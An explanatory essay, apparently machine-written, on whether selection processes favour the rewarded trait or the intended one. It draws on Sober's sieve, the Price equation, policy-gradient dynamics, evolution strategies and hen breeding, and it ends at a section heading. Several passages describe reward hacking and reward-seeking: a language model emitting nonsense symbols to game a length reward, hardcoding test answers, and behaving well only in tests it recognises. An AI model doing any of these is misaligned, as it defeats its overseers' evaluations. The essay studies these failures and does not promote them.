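# Do optimisation processes select for what is rewarded or for what was intended?

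## What does it mean to select for a trait?

A selection process is any procedure that produces variants, scores them, and makes the high scorers more common or more influential. Natural selection works this way, and so do animal breeding and the training of neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind most current artificial intelligence. Someone who runs such a process on purpose usually wants a particular property, called the intended trait, such as calmness in dogs or safe driving in a self-driving car. But the process responds to the score, and a variant can score highly without having the intended trait.

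When a farmer sprays a field with DDT, the insects in it differ in how much of the poison they can survive, and their offspring tend to resemble them. Surviving and leaving young serves as the score, though no one assigns it. A variant's fitness is the rate at which copies of it appear, relative to its rivals. After some generations, most of the insects descend from resistant ones, and the genes that made them resistant persist. The process has selected for resistance, although the farmer intended to have fewer insects. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin's classic list, which Luque (2016) uses in *From Toys to Games*, such a process needs only variation, differences in fitness and heredity.

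In selective breeding, a person judges which animals reproduce. Suppose a breeder wants dogs that are calm at home, and she picks the parents of each generation by watching every puppy for ten minutes with a stranger. The puppies vary, the breeder scores their behaviour during the visit, and whatever the chosen parents pass on to their litters persists. Being quiet with a stranger for ten minutes is a proxy for calmness, which means that it goes with the intended trait in the situations where scoring happens but may not go with it elsewhere. A frightened puppy that freezes will also be quiet, so it can score as well as a calm one.

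Training by reward looks less like breeding, because there is usually just one network and it leaves no offspring. The network serves as a policy, the rule by which an agent, such as a game-playing program, chooses its actions. The choice is partly random, so attempts at the same task differ, and these attempts are the variants. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, gives each attempt a number called the reward. Gradient descent then slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Only this change carries over to the next attempts, and it makes actions like the well-rewarded ones more likely.

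### Where the intention enters

The breeder's wish for calm dogs affects her dogs only through what she writes down and where she watches. (She also chose her founding stock, as a programmer chooses a network's structure and starting values, but those choices come before the first score.) Machine learning has a compact notation for this. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe the stand-in target of training as two things together, a loss function and a data distribution. A loss function $\ell$ is a score turned upside down: lower is better, and a reward with a minus sign in front of it counts as a loss. The distribution $D$ fixes which situations come up and how often. Training then looks for the network $h$ that makes

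$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\ell(h,x)]$$

as small as possible, which is the average loss over situations $x$ from $D$. The designer's purpose has no symbol of its own in this expression. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call the pair of loss and distribution a proxy. "Training proxy" is a clearer name for it, since the breeder's proxy is a property of her dogs and not of her method.

Their main example, a self-driving car, shows that the loss and the data distribution both matter. Nobody knows how to express safe and comfortable driving as a formula, so engineers may train the network to imitate human drivers. A loss that favours imitation also favours bad human habits, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign. The data distribution can cause a separate problem. Suppose that network A predicts human steering on wide roads slightly better than network B does, but has a 50% chance of hitting a rare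 obstacle. Because the data contains mostly wide roads and very few obstacles, A can have the lower average loss and still be a catastrophically worse driver.

### Sober's sieve

Even when the score is settled, a winner has many properties, and it can be hard to say which of them the process selected for. The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the standard distinction, between selection of and selection for, in 1984 using his young son's toy. A closed cylinder holds a stack of discs with holes in them, wide at the top and narrower further down. Someone puts in balls of several sizes and shakes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in Luque's retelling these happen to be green. (They are black in Sober's own text, which the blog post *Is Hodges' model a selection machine?* (2017) quotes.) There was selection of both the green balls and the small ones, but selection for smallness only,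 since the balls fell because they were small. A large green ball would have stayed near the top.

*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection for a trait from selection of a trait. Selection for a trait means that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with the trait are fitter on average than those without it, for whatever reason, and so tend to become more common. The same definitions apply to breeding and training if we replace "survive and reproduce better" with "score higher".

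In *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that this distinction applies to natural selection. Their example was the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. If the two traits occur in exactly the same animals, they argued, there can be selection for pumping but not for thumping only if nature has a mind that prefers one of them, or if there are general laws about which traits selection is for. They accepted neither. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replied that this is an ordinary causal question that experiments can answer. Experimenters could stop a heart from pumping while it still thumps, then muffle the thump while it still pumps, and see how the animal fares in each case. Geneticists do something similar when two genes always occur together, knocking out one, then the other, then both. The experimenters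 have minds, but the causal fact they uncover existed before they ran the experiment.

Sober's argument seems stronger. Fodor had conceded that the toy's mechanism determines which property is selected for, and Sober reasonably asks why mechanisms in nature could not do the same. His reply is uncomfortable for designers, because it implies that causes determine what is selected for, whatever the breeder intends. She may want calm dogs, but if her puppies score well because they freeze in fear, there is selection for freezing in fear. She may also get traits that did nothing to raise the scores. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so selection for a useful gene can also spread a harmful one nearby.

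The toy's one real defect as a picture of selection is that it removes balls without copying any. Luque proposes an on-screen game in which no ball disappears. In each generation, every blue ball adds two copies of itself and every red ball adds one. Starting from one ball of each colour, the seventh generation has 547 blue balls and 53 red. There is selection for being blue but none for size, since all the balls are equally large. Gradient descent is closer to this game than to the sieve, because it makes well-rewarded actions more probable and their alternatives less probable without discarding any network.

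### Three ways to miss

An intended trait can fail to appear simply because no puppy in the litter has it, or because parents do not pass it to their offspring. The failures that need explaining are those in which selection works but produces something else. This happens in three ways: the score is wrong, the cases scored do not distinguish the intended trait from others, or what is selected pursues the score itself.

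The simplest case is a score that measures the wrong thing. *Why Agent Foundations?* retells a possibly fictional story about a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and it produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. They switched to rewarding total weight, and it produced nails like lumps of steel. Both times, the factory scored well in the situation the planners were measuring, and counting or weighing the nails more carefully would have changed nothing.

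With uninformative cases, the score is right but the designer applies it in the wrong situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a cow detector trained and tested on photographs of cows in grassy fields. Its makers want it to recognise cows, and that is what they score. But as long as cows and grass appear together, a detector that relies on the grass does as well as one that relies on the animal, though it may miss a cow standing on sand. The cow on sand is a distinguishing case, a situation in which pursuing the proxy and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. In Sober's terms, if both detectors score the same, there is no selection for one over the other. There is selection for labelling these photographs correctly, and something besides the score, perhaps which feature is easier to learn, determines how the winning detector does it.

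People also pursue the score. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) tells of a relative who planned a long European holiday with two old friends and looked forward to museums, operas and slow dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They refused to go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not yet met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided to put step counts first. In the general pattern that *Value Capture* describes, people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of those values, and the simplified versions come to dominate their practical reasoning. The counterpart in a trained system is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions according to beliefs about what the grader rewards.

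Nguyen's story also contains a wrong score, since a step count is a poor measure of a good holiday. Changing the scoring would reveal whether the behaviour is pursuit of the score. If the devices began to count stairs, the friends would presumably start climbing towers. The cow detector would keep relying on grass after any change to the scoring, unless its makers retrained it.

The difference determines which repair to try. If the score is wrong, the repair is a better measurement, and if the cases are uninformative, it is a wider range of cases. Neither repair is certain to stop a system from pursuing the score, because a system that acts on its beliefs about the grader may behave well in any test it recognises as a test.

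### Goodhart's law and the case against maximising a proxy

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that when people turn a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point to an exception in mathematics. When the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, passing the check is the same as doing the job. This raises the question of when maximising a proxy does harm.

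*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) challenges maximising a fixed proxy but leaves room for using proxies, since the things people value are often too complicated to measure. Neth starts from a model published by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020. In this model, a state of the world is a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility, which measures how good the state is, can depend on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one feature means decreasing another. When the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it omits is therefore at its lowest value. Otherwise, one could reduce an omitted feature slightly, use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and so raise the proxy further.

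In Neth's worked example, the features are happiness ($x$) and beauty ($y$). True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. Someone who cannot measure beauty and maximises happiness alone ends with $y$ at zero and both $x$ and utility at about 4.25. This is a clear loss if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but a small improvement if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4.

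The second starting point shows that the theorem alone does not make maximisation harmful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a further condition to derive harm, but Neth rejects it, partly because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's own condition, Actual Balance, requires that some feature left out of the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. When this condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its publication count. At first the count and the research may improve together. Later the department floods journals with variations on the same paper, and if no number of insignificant papers can make up for the lost significance, it ends up worse than it started.

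These results concern the long run and do not show how soon maximising a proxy starts to make things worse. Neth accepts that it can help for a while and suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires somebody to notice. Neth calls this change proxy failure, a term from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024), which traces the pattern through neuroscience, economics and ecology. The model also deals mainly with wrong scores, but the cow detector, for example, can fail on sand even though its score leaves out nothing its makers care about.

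### What would count as a yes or a no

By Sober's definition, optimisation processes almost automatically select for what is rewarded, because selection is for whatever caused the higher score. It remains open whether the rewarded trait in a given process is also the intended one. Two findings are needed to show that it is. First, varying the intended trait while holding the proxy fixed should change the score, as in the experiment on the heart. Second, the resulting animal or system should behave as intended in cases that distinguish the trait from the proxy. The rewarded trait is not the intended one if variants with only the proxy score just as well and win, or if the winner follows the proxy when the two diverge. The dog breeder could find out by keeping her quietest puppies at home for a month.

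Any such answer holds for some range of situations, and the width of that range can partly be calculated. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single training proxy with a large collection of specific requirements, each with its own loss, distribution and threshold for what is acceptable. A car might have to meet one requirement for ordinary roads and another for hazards, so that smooth driving on ordinary roads cannot make up for collisions when there are hazards. They compare how badly the system violates the requirements it trained on with how badly it violates fresh ones from the same population. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1 and violations squared, their simplest method can estimate that gap to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, from about 3,500 fresh requirements and 70,000 fresh examples. The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirement that someone thought to include.

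## How does reward change a population or a neural network?

A dog breeder who keeps her quietest puppies can calculate how much quieter the next generation will be. The same formula applies to every other trait her dogs have, including those she never looked at. A similar formula describes how reward changes a neural network, and for one kind of training step the two formulas are identical.

### The Price equation

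George Price, working in London around 1970, found a general expression for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form it is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Here $z$ is the value of a trait in one individual, $\bar{z}$ is its average in the population, and $\Delta\bar{z}$ is the change in that average. Fitness, $w$, is the individual's number of offspring, and dividing it by the population average, $\bar{w}$, gives fitness relative to others. The covariance $\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)$ is the average of $w$ times $z$, minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

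This form assumes that offspring have, on average, the same trait value as their parents. The full equation has a second term for cases where they do not, for instance because of mutation. *Price's equation made clear* describes selection as the change that comes from altered frequencies and transmission as all other change.

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the breeder has four dogs that produce copies of themselves instead of mating. Two are quiet with strangers, and she lets each have three puppies. The two that bark get one puppy each. Average fitness is 2, and the covariance between quietness and fitness is 0.5, so the share of quiet dogs rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose also that both quiet dogs and one of the barkers have white paws. The covariance between white paws and fitness is 0.25, so the share of dogs with white paws rises by 0.25/2 = 0.125, from 0.75 to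 0.875.

The white paws did not cause any dog to get a puppy. But any trait that covaries with fitness becomes more common, whatever the reason for the covariance. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* describes this covariance as a statistical association. In Sober's terms, the simple Price equation measures selection *of* a trait. To establish selection *for* the trait, one has to add something about causes. According to *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, Otsuka and Okasha have done this with Judea Pearl's methods for calculating the effects of interventions. For example, the breeder could intervene by dyeing the barker's white paws brown and seeing whether the dog still gets one puppy.

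The biologist Steven Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes the covariance as a slope times a variance. The slope is how steeply fitness rises with the trait, and the variance is how much individuals differ in it. If either is zero, nothing changes. For example, if all four dogs had barked, no scoring rule could have made the next generation quieter, because the variance would have been zero.

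### From offspring to probabilities

Now let the trait be membership of a type, so that $z$ is 1 for individuals of type $i$ and 0 for everyone else. The average of $z$ is then the type's share of the population, $p_i$, and the covariance works out as $p_i(w_i - \bar{w})$. If we take very small steps and write the score as $R$, we get the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R}), \qquad \bar{R} = \sum_j p_j R_j.$$

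A type spreads if it scores above the average $\bar{R}$. Its growth is proportional to its current share of the population, since only existing members can have offspring.

For a trained agent, $p_i$ can be the probability that it chooses behaviour $i$. In the simplest kind of policy, called a softmax policy, each behaviour has one parameter $\theta_i$, and

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}.$$

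Raising one parameter makes its behaviour more likely and all the others less likely. The agent's average reward is again $\bar{R}$, and a small increase in $\theta_i$ changes it at the rate $p_i(R_i - \bar{R})$. Gradient descent on the loss, which here means climbing the average reward, moves each parameter at that rate:

$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(R_i - \bar{R}).$$

This is the policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning (training by reward). In it, reward is only a number that sets the size and direction of a change. Whether an agent also comes to aim at reward is a separate question.

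The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation, but the left-hand side is a parameter and not a probability. Converting one into the other multiplies by $p_i$ a second time, so a rare behaviour is at a greater disadvantage here than in a population. The difference disappears if training uses the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step is the steepest one for a given movement of the parameters, while a natural gradient step is the steepest for a given change in the probabilities. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, go through the algebra. The ordinary gradient equals a matrix $F$, built from the probabilities, times the list of rewards. The natural gradient cancels $F$ and leaves

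$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = R_i,$$

apart from a constant added to every parameter, which does not affect the policy. The probabilities then follow the replicator equation exactly. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) shows that the match also holds for separate steps: each one multiplies a behaviour's probability by $e$ to the power of its reward and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Three behaviours

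Suppose an agent can do three things. The intended behaviour has reward 1 and starts training with probability 0.01. A proxy behaviour has reward 0.9 and starts with probability 0.30. Doing neither has reward 0 and starts with probability 0.69.

The mean reward is $0.01 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.9 = 0.28$. Under the plain policy gradient, the parameter for the intended behaviour therefore grows at $0.01 \times 0.72 = 0.0072$, and the parameter for the proxy at $0.30 \times 0.62 = 0.186$. The proxy's parameter grows about 26 times as fast despite the proxy's lower reward, because the agent chooses the proxy 30 times as often.

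The intended behaviour does better under the replicator rule. The ratio of its probability to the proxy's grows at a rate that depends only on the difference in reward, so it grows as $e^{0.1t}$. The ratio starts at 1/30 and reaches 1 when $t = \ln 30 / 0.1$, which is about 34 steps at unit rate. Training looks nearly finished long before then. After 5 steps, the proxy has a probability of 93% and the intended behaviour 5%, and mean reward has risen from 0.28 to 0.88. Mean reward rises by only another 0.07 over the next 29 steps.

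The wait is far longer with the plain policy gradient. The figures in the right-hand column below come from integrating the rule with exact rewards. The change of variables $v_i = e^{-\theta_i}$, which Barzdukas and colleagues use in their proof, makes this integration easy.

| | Replicator rule | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reaches 90% probability | step 4 | step 10 |
| Lowest probability of the intended behaviour | 0.01, at the start | 0.0004, around step 7,200 |
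| Intended behaviour draws level with the proxy | step 34 | around step 28,000 |

So the best-rewarded behaviour first becomes 25 times rarer than it was before training began.

### Why learning stalls on the proxy

At the start, the agent mostly produces neither the proxy behaviour nor the intended one, so the mean reward is only 0.28 and the proxy's reward is far above it. By the time the useless behaviour has almost gone, the mean is close to 0.9 and the proxy has almost no advantage over it. The intended behaviour's advantage is then only 0.1, and the rule multiplies that by the behaviour's tiny probability.

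Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Their example is nearly the same as this one, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action starts with a probability of 0.01, the plain policy gradient needs over 7,000 iterations to escape. According to their condition for escape, when the proxy is dominant, the best action's parameter gains on the proxy's only if the best action is likely enough relative to the worst one. In the three-behaviour example, it has to be 4.5 times as likely as doing neither, but it starts out 69 times less likely. *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) describes the same effect as a gravity well and warns that the best action may lose probability.

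In this example, making the intended behaviour slightly more likely always raises the score a little, so the proxy is not strictly a local optimum, which is a point where every small change makes the score worse. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the plain rule eventually reaches the best action. For a suitable step size, the shortfall in reward after $t$ steps is at most $5/(t c^2)$, where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has had so far. When $c$ is 0.0004, this bound is about 31 million divided by $t$. The bound is loose, but it shows why a proof of eventual success gives little assurance that a training run will succeed within its budget.

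Real training has the further disadvantage that it can only estimate these equations from a sample of attempts. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the intended behaviour has a probability of 0.01 and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no example of it. If the probability is 0.0004, about 99.7% contain none.

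A behaviour that never occurs never receives reward, and if $p_i$ is zero, both equations give it no growth, as in Frank's case of zero variance. A softmax policy cannot reach exactly zero, since that would take infinite parameters, but it can come close enough for learning to stall. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) points out that when a policy puts nearly all its probability on one action, the expected gradient is close to zero and there is hardly any random variation, so the agent stays where it is. Similarly, if no insect in a field carries a mutation for DDT resistance, spraying more often does not produce one.

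In real networks, behaviours share parameters, so reinforcing one behaviour can also make a related, untried one more likely. But the untried behaviour has never been rewarded or penalised, so the scoring doesn't ensure that this side effect is desirable.

One answer is to make the agent explore, for instance by giving it a bonus for varied choices. This speeds up learning but shifts the optimum, because the agent is now rewarded for variety itself. Mei and Osband instead leave the reward unchanged and weight each term of the gradient by a function of the action's advantage and its rarity, so that rare failures count for very little while rare successes keep most of their weight. In the limiting version of their method, which ignores below-average actions, the time needed to escape a bad action grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the best action was. They also construct a counterexample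 in which situations share parameters and the method gets stuck, but it beat the plain rule in a test with a small neural network on images of digits.

This all assumes that the intended behaviour earns more reward than the proxy. In the three-behaviour example, its advantage is 0.1. For the cow detector, trained only on photographs of cows in grass, the advantage is zero because relying on the grass earns just as much. If we set both rewards to 1, the proxy stays 30 times as likely as the intended behaviour under the replicator rule. Under the plain policy gradient the gap widens, because whichever of several equally rewarded options starts ahead keeps extending its lead, as Barzdukas and colleagues prove. Better exploration cannot fix this because there is no better-rewarded behaviour to find.

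### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also used a language model to watch an unscored trait spread. They took multiple-choice science questions and made two versions of each, identical except for a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Then they trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly on A and refuses to answer on B, and Bob does the reverse. Both begin by giving their names. After this stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the rest.

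The model then underwent reinforcement learning on A questions only, which rewarded correct answers but not the name. After this, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma model's 65%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The result held for three other models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

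Refusing B questions could not have earned any reward, since no B questions appeared during this stage. The tendency to refuse them spread for the same reason as the white paws, because whenever the model was Alice, it both scored well on A questions and was disposed to refuse B questions. The researchers deliberately created this association, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like it. How tightly dispositions are linked in ordinary models would have to be measured separately. But the experiment shows that reinforcement learning can work largely by selecting among a model's existing policies, and that this selection can ruin performance on questions the model is able to answer.

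### How alike are evolution and gradient descent?

The shared algebra has tempted people to treat evolution and gradient descent as the same thing. Frank makes the most general case for a common structure. In his notation, a learning step is

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}.$$

The force $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The matrix $\mathbf{M}$ converts these slopes into movement and can make some directions easier to move in than others. The bias $\mathbf{b}$ includes momentum, which carries a step on in the direction of earlier ones, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. In a population, $\mathbf{M}$ is the covariance matrix of the traits, and Frank derives the slopes from the Price equation. If the members of the population become nearly identical, the slopes become ordinary gradients. Plain gradient descent is the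 case in which $\mathbf{M}$ scales all directions equally.

Frank says that this is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. We can use it to decide where to look for differences between two processes, chiefly in $\mathbf{M}$. But because the formula fits almost every learning algorithm, it cannot show that any two of them will produce similar results.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam et al., 2020) gives a narrower result that explains more about the mechanism. A single network's parameters undergo random mutations, each accepted with a probability that depends on its effect on the loss. As the mutations become vanishingly small, this process becomes equivalent to a simple, noisy form of gradient descent, even though it never calculates a gradient. In simulations, the correspondence also holds for mutations of ordinary size.

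This removes one supposed difference between evolution and gradient descent, at least for small steps. Calculating the gradient avoids a great many trials, but the direction that improves performance stays the same. Large mutations, however, can jump across a region of poor performance that a gradient step would never enter.

Whitelam uses a single network rather than a population. A natural population can hold many variants, including some that are currently doing slightly worse, whereas gradient descent keeps one set of parameters and gets its variety from randomness in the policy's choices. Most of that variety disappears once the policy settles on the proxy. A population can also lose its variants to a fast-spreading proxy, as the replicator equation shows, so a population helps only if something maintains its variety.

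In sexual reproduction, recombination shuffles genes into new combinations every generation. If white paws and quietness depend on different genes, recombination separates the two traits, more slowly the closer together the genes lie, and white paws stop spreading. Gradient descent has no recombination, but it adjusts each parameter according to that parameter's own effect on the score, so a parameter with no effect does not move just because its neighbour does.

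Correlated changes matter more for the question of proxies. In an animal population, a gene that affects several traits makes them change together, which shows up in the off-diagonal entries of Frank's $\mathbf{M}$. In a network, the same parameters serve many behaviours, so a step that improves one behaviour alters others. The details differ greatly, but in both cases the result has properties that nobody scored. These links determine what happens to Alice's answers on B.

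The differences between evolution and gradient descent therefore affect how long a process stays stuck on a proxy and which unscored traits develop alongside the scored ones. They are no reason to think that either process would favour the intended trait over a proxy that earns the same score.

### Does evolving a language model reduce reward hacking?

Until recently, most of this comparison was theoretical for large networks. It is now possible to train the same language model both ways. Evolution strategies (ES) start from one model, make $N$ copies, add random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the parameters of each, and score every copy. The original then moves to

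$$\theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the step size and $Z_n$ is a copy's score, rescaled so that the average over all copies is zero. Because of that rescaling, the sum is the covariance between score and noise. It is the Price equation, applied to billions of parameters at once.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, compared reward hacking, or scoring well by an unintended solution, under GRPO and evolution strategies (ES). They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close the answer's length was to that of a reference answer, such as "Red" for "Name one primary color", and not on whether the answer was right. With GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols, unless there was a strong enough penalty for drifting away from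 the original model's outputs. With ES, the model never did this, even without such a penalty, and its average reward was just as high.

Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO explores one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, which gives it many chances to find a single symbol that earns reward. ES explores by changing whole models, and its score depends on how all the noisy copies perform. A hack that works only at one precise parameter setting will fail in most copies. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) draws a similar contrast between reinforcing a single action and evaluating "patterns of life".

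The explanation is plausible, but Qiu and colleagues say it still needs direct evidence. Even if it is right, it applies only to hacks that a little noise disrupts. A model that has learned to recognise a program's tests and hardcode the answers might keep doing so despite the noise, and ES would then reinforce this like any other success. The finding also comes from only one model and one artificial reward, with four runs for each setting.

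It also does not extend to every kind of evolutionary search. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with a baseline that evolves written strategies under the same reward. A language model combines two parent strategies and mutates the result, and the highest-scoring candidates stay in the population. This process changes no parameters, so an explanation based on parameter noise gives no reason to expect the search to avoid loopholes.

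A method can also miss loopholes because it is a weaker optimiser, and the evidence on whether ES is weaker than GRPO conflicts. Qiu and colleagues reported that ES beat GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, by 60.5% to 32.5% for one 3-billion-parameter model. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared the methods on four tasks with two smaller models, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by a few points. They also found that ES damaged older abilities. During ES training on Countdown, the model's score on an unrelated common-sense test fell by about 10% from its best value, and its parameters moved about a thousand times as far as under GRPO.

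Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, dispute that such forgetting is inevitable. They find that most of the parameter movement under ES has little effect on what the model does, and that a small set of larger changes accounts for the gains. They attribute the earlier forgetting to overfitting on small training sets (Abdi and colleagues used 200 examples per task). Qiu and colleagues' results fit this reading, since their ES models stayed closer to the original model's outputs than comparable GRPO models did. Distance in parameters is a poor guide to change in behaviour, which is why natural gradients are used.

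Ba and colleagues' main result bears on stalling. They compared GRPO and ES using the same amount of computing, and measured how often a single answer was correct and how often at least one of 16 or 32 was. GRPO improved single answers more. But in 15 of 18 comparisons on models trained with school mathematics, it left the model less likely than before to find a correct answer in both 16 and 32 tries. ES improved both measures on average. Probability explains part of the difference. Two copies that succeed 50% and 0% of the time have a 50% chance of at least one success between them, while two attempts by a model that succeeds 25% of the time have a 44% chance.

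Keeping more kinds of answer within reach makes rare intended behaviours less likely to disappear before they earn any reward. The same is true of rare exploits, and the noise favours neither. ES also makes no update when an all-or-nothing reward gives every copy the same result, because there is no covariance. Cho and Han show in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* that the chance of this depends partly on the model's initial accuracy. A graded reward can work with a population of one, whereas an all-or-nothing reward often needs about 30.

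Some researchers now combine evolutionary and gradient methods. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) takes one answer from each of several noisy copies of a model and uses the answers for an ordinary gradient update. The reward comes from a majority vote among the copies, so no one has to supply the correct answers. But a mistake that most copies make is also rewarded.

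## What happened when breeders and programmers selected on a measurement?

Farmers often keep several laying hens in each cage, so the number of eggs a hen lays depends partly on her cage-mates. Hens compete for feed, pull out each other's feathers and sometimes kill and eat a cage-mate. A breeder who selects the best layers can choose badly even with accurate egg counts, because the counts leave out what each hen does to the others.

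Geneticists deal with this by giving each animal two breeding values. A breeding value is the part of an animal's effect on a trait that comes from genes it can pass on. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, set out the theory. The direct breeding value, $A_D$, is an animal's effect on its own performance, and the social breeding value, $A_S$, is its effect on the performance of each group-mate. In a group of $n$ animals, one animal's genes act once on itself and $n-1$ times on others, so its total breeding value is

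$$A_D + (n-1)A_S.$$

Suppose nine hens share a cage and each would lay 200 eggs, but one has genes that make her push the others away from the feed. She lays 3 more eggs, and each of her 8 mates lays half an egg fewer, so her total breeding value is $3 + 8 \times (-0.5) = -1$. But she lays 203 eggs while her mates lay 199.5, so the breeder picks her. However many such hens the cage holds, each lays 3.5 more eggs than a cage-mate without the genes, so the breeder keeps picking them. Once all nine hens have the genes, each gains 3 eggs by pushing and loses 4 by being pushed, so each lays 199.

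In terms of the Price equation, selection raises the egg count in every generation, but the transmission term more than cancels the gain because the daughters of pushy hens live among other daughters of pushy hens. The breeder has chosen the wrong unit of selection, which is the thing that a process scores and then keeps or discards. She scores single hens, but her income depends on whole cages.

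### When choosing the best makes the next generation worse

The response to selection depends on the accuracy of selection, which is the correlation between the breeder's score and the total breeding value. If this correlation is negative, stricter selection makes the population get worse faster.

When a breeder selects individuals, the score is the animal's own performance. If the cage-mates are unrelated to her, their genes have no connection with hers, and only the direct part of her performance carries information about what she will pass on. The accuracy is then

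$$\frac{\sigma^2_{A_D} + (n-1)\,\sigma_{A_{DS}}}{\sigma_{TBV}\,\sigma_P}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{A_D}$ is the variance of the direct breeding values and $\sigma_{A_{DS}}$ is their covariance with the social ones. The denominator is the product of the standard deviations of the total breeding value and of performance, so it is positive. The covariance is negative if animals that do well themselves tend to harm others. In a nine-bird cage the formula multiplies the covariance by 8, so the accuracy is negative when the covariance is below $-\sigma^2_{A_D}/8$.

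Relatedness, $r$, changes this. It is 0 for unrelated animals, 0.25 for half sibs, 0.5 for full sibs and 1 for clones. The numerator becomes

$$r\,\sigma^2_{TBV} + (1-r)\left[\sigma^2_{A_D} + (n-1)\,\sigma_{A_{DS}}\right],$$

and its first term cannot be negative. A hen that pecks her sisters probably has sisters that peck her, so her own record now includes some of the damage that genes like hers cause.

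Ellen and colleagues put published estimates for laying hens into these formulas. They predicted how many days of survival one generation of selection would add, for the same strength of selection throughout:

| Cage-mates | Purebred, best hens | Purebred, best cages | Crossbred, best hens | Crossbred, best cages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9.7 | 9.6 | −8.1 | 10.5 |
| Half sibs | 12.6 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 17.5 |
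| Full sibs | 15.5 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 24.1 |

Selecting the longest-lived crossbred hens from cages of strangers should shorten the lives of the next generation by about eight days, while the same method should lengthen them in the purebred lines. The results differ because of the correlation between a hen's genetic effect on her own survival and her genetic effect on the survival of her cagemates. This correlation ranged from −0.37 to −0.83 in the crossbreds and did not differ significantly from zero in the purebreds. Correlations of this kind also vary across other species and traits. The correlation is 0.90 for bite marks in mink, because animals that bite more are also bitten more, and about 0.01 for daily weight gain in pigs.

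### Beetles and quail

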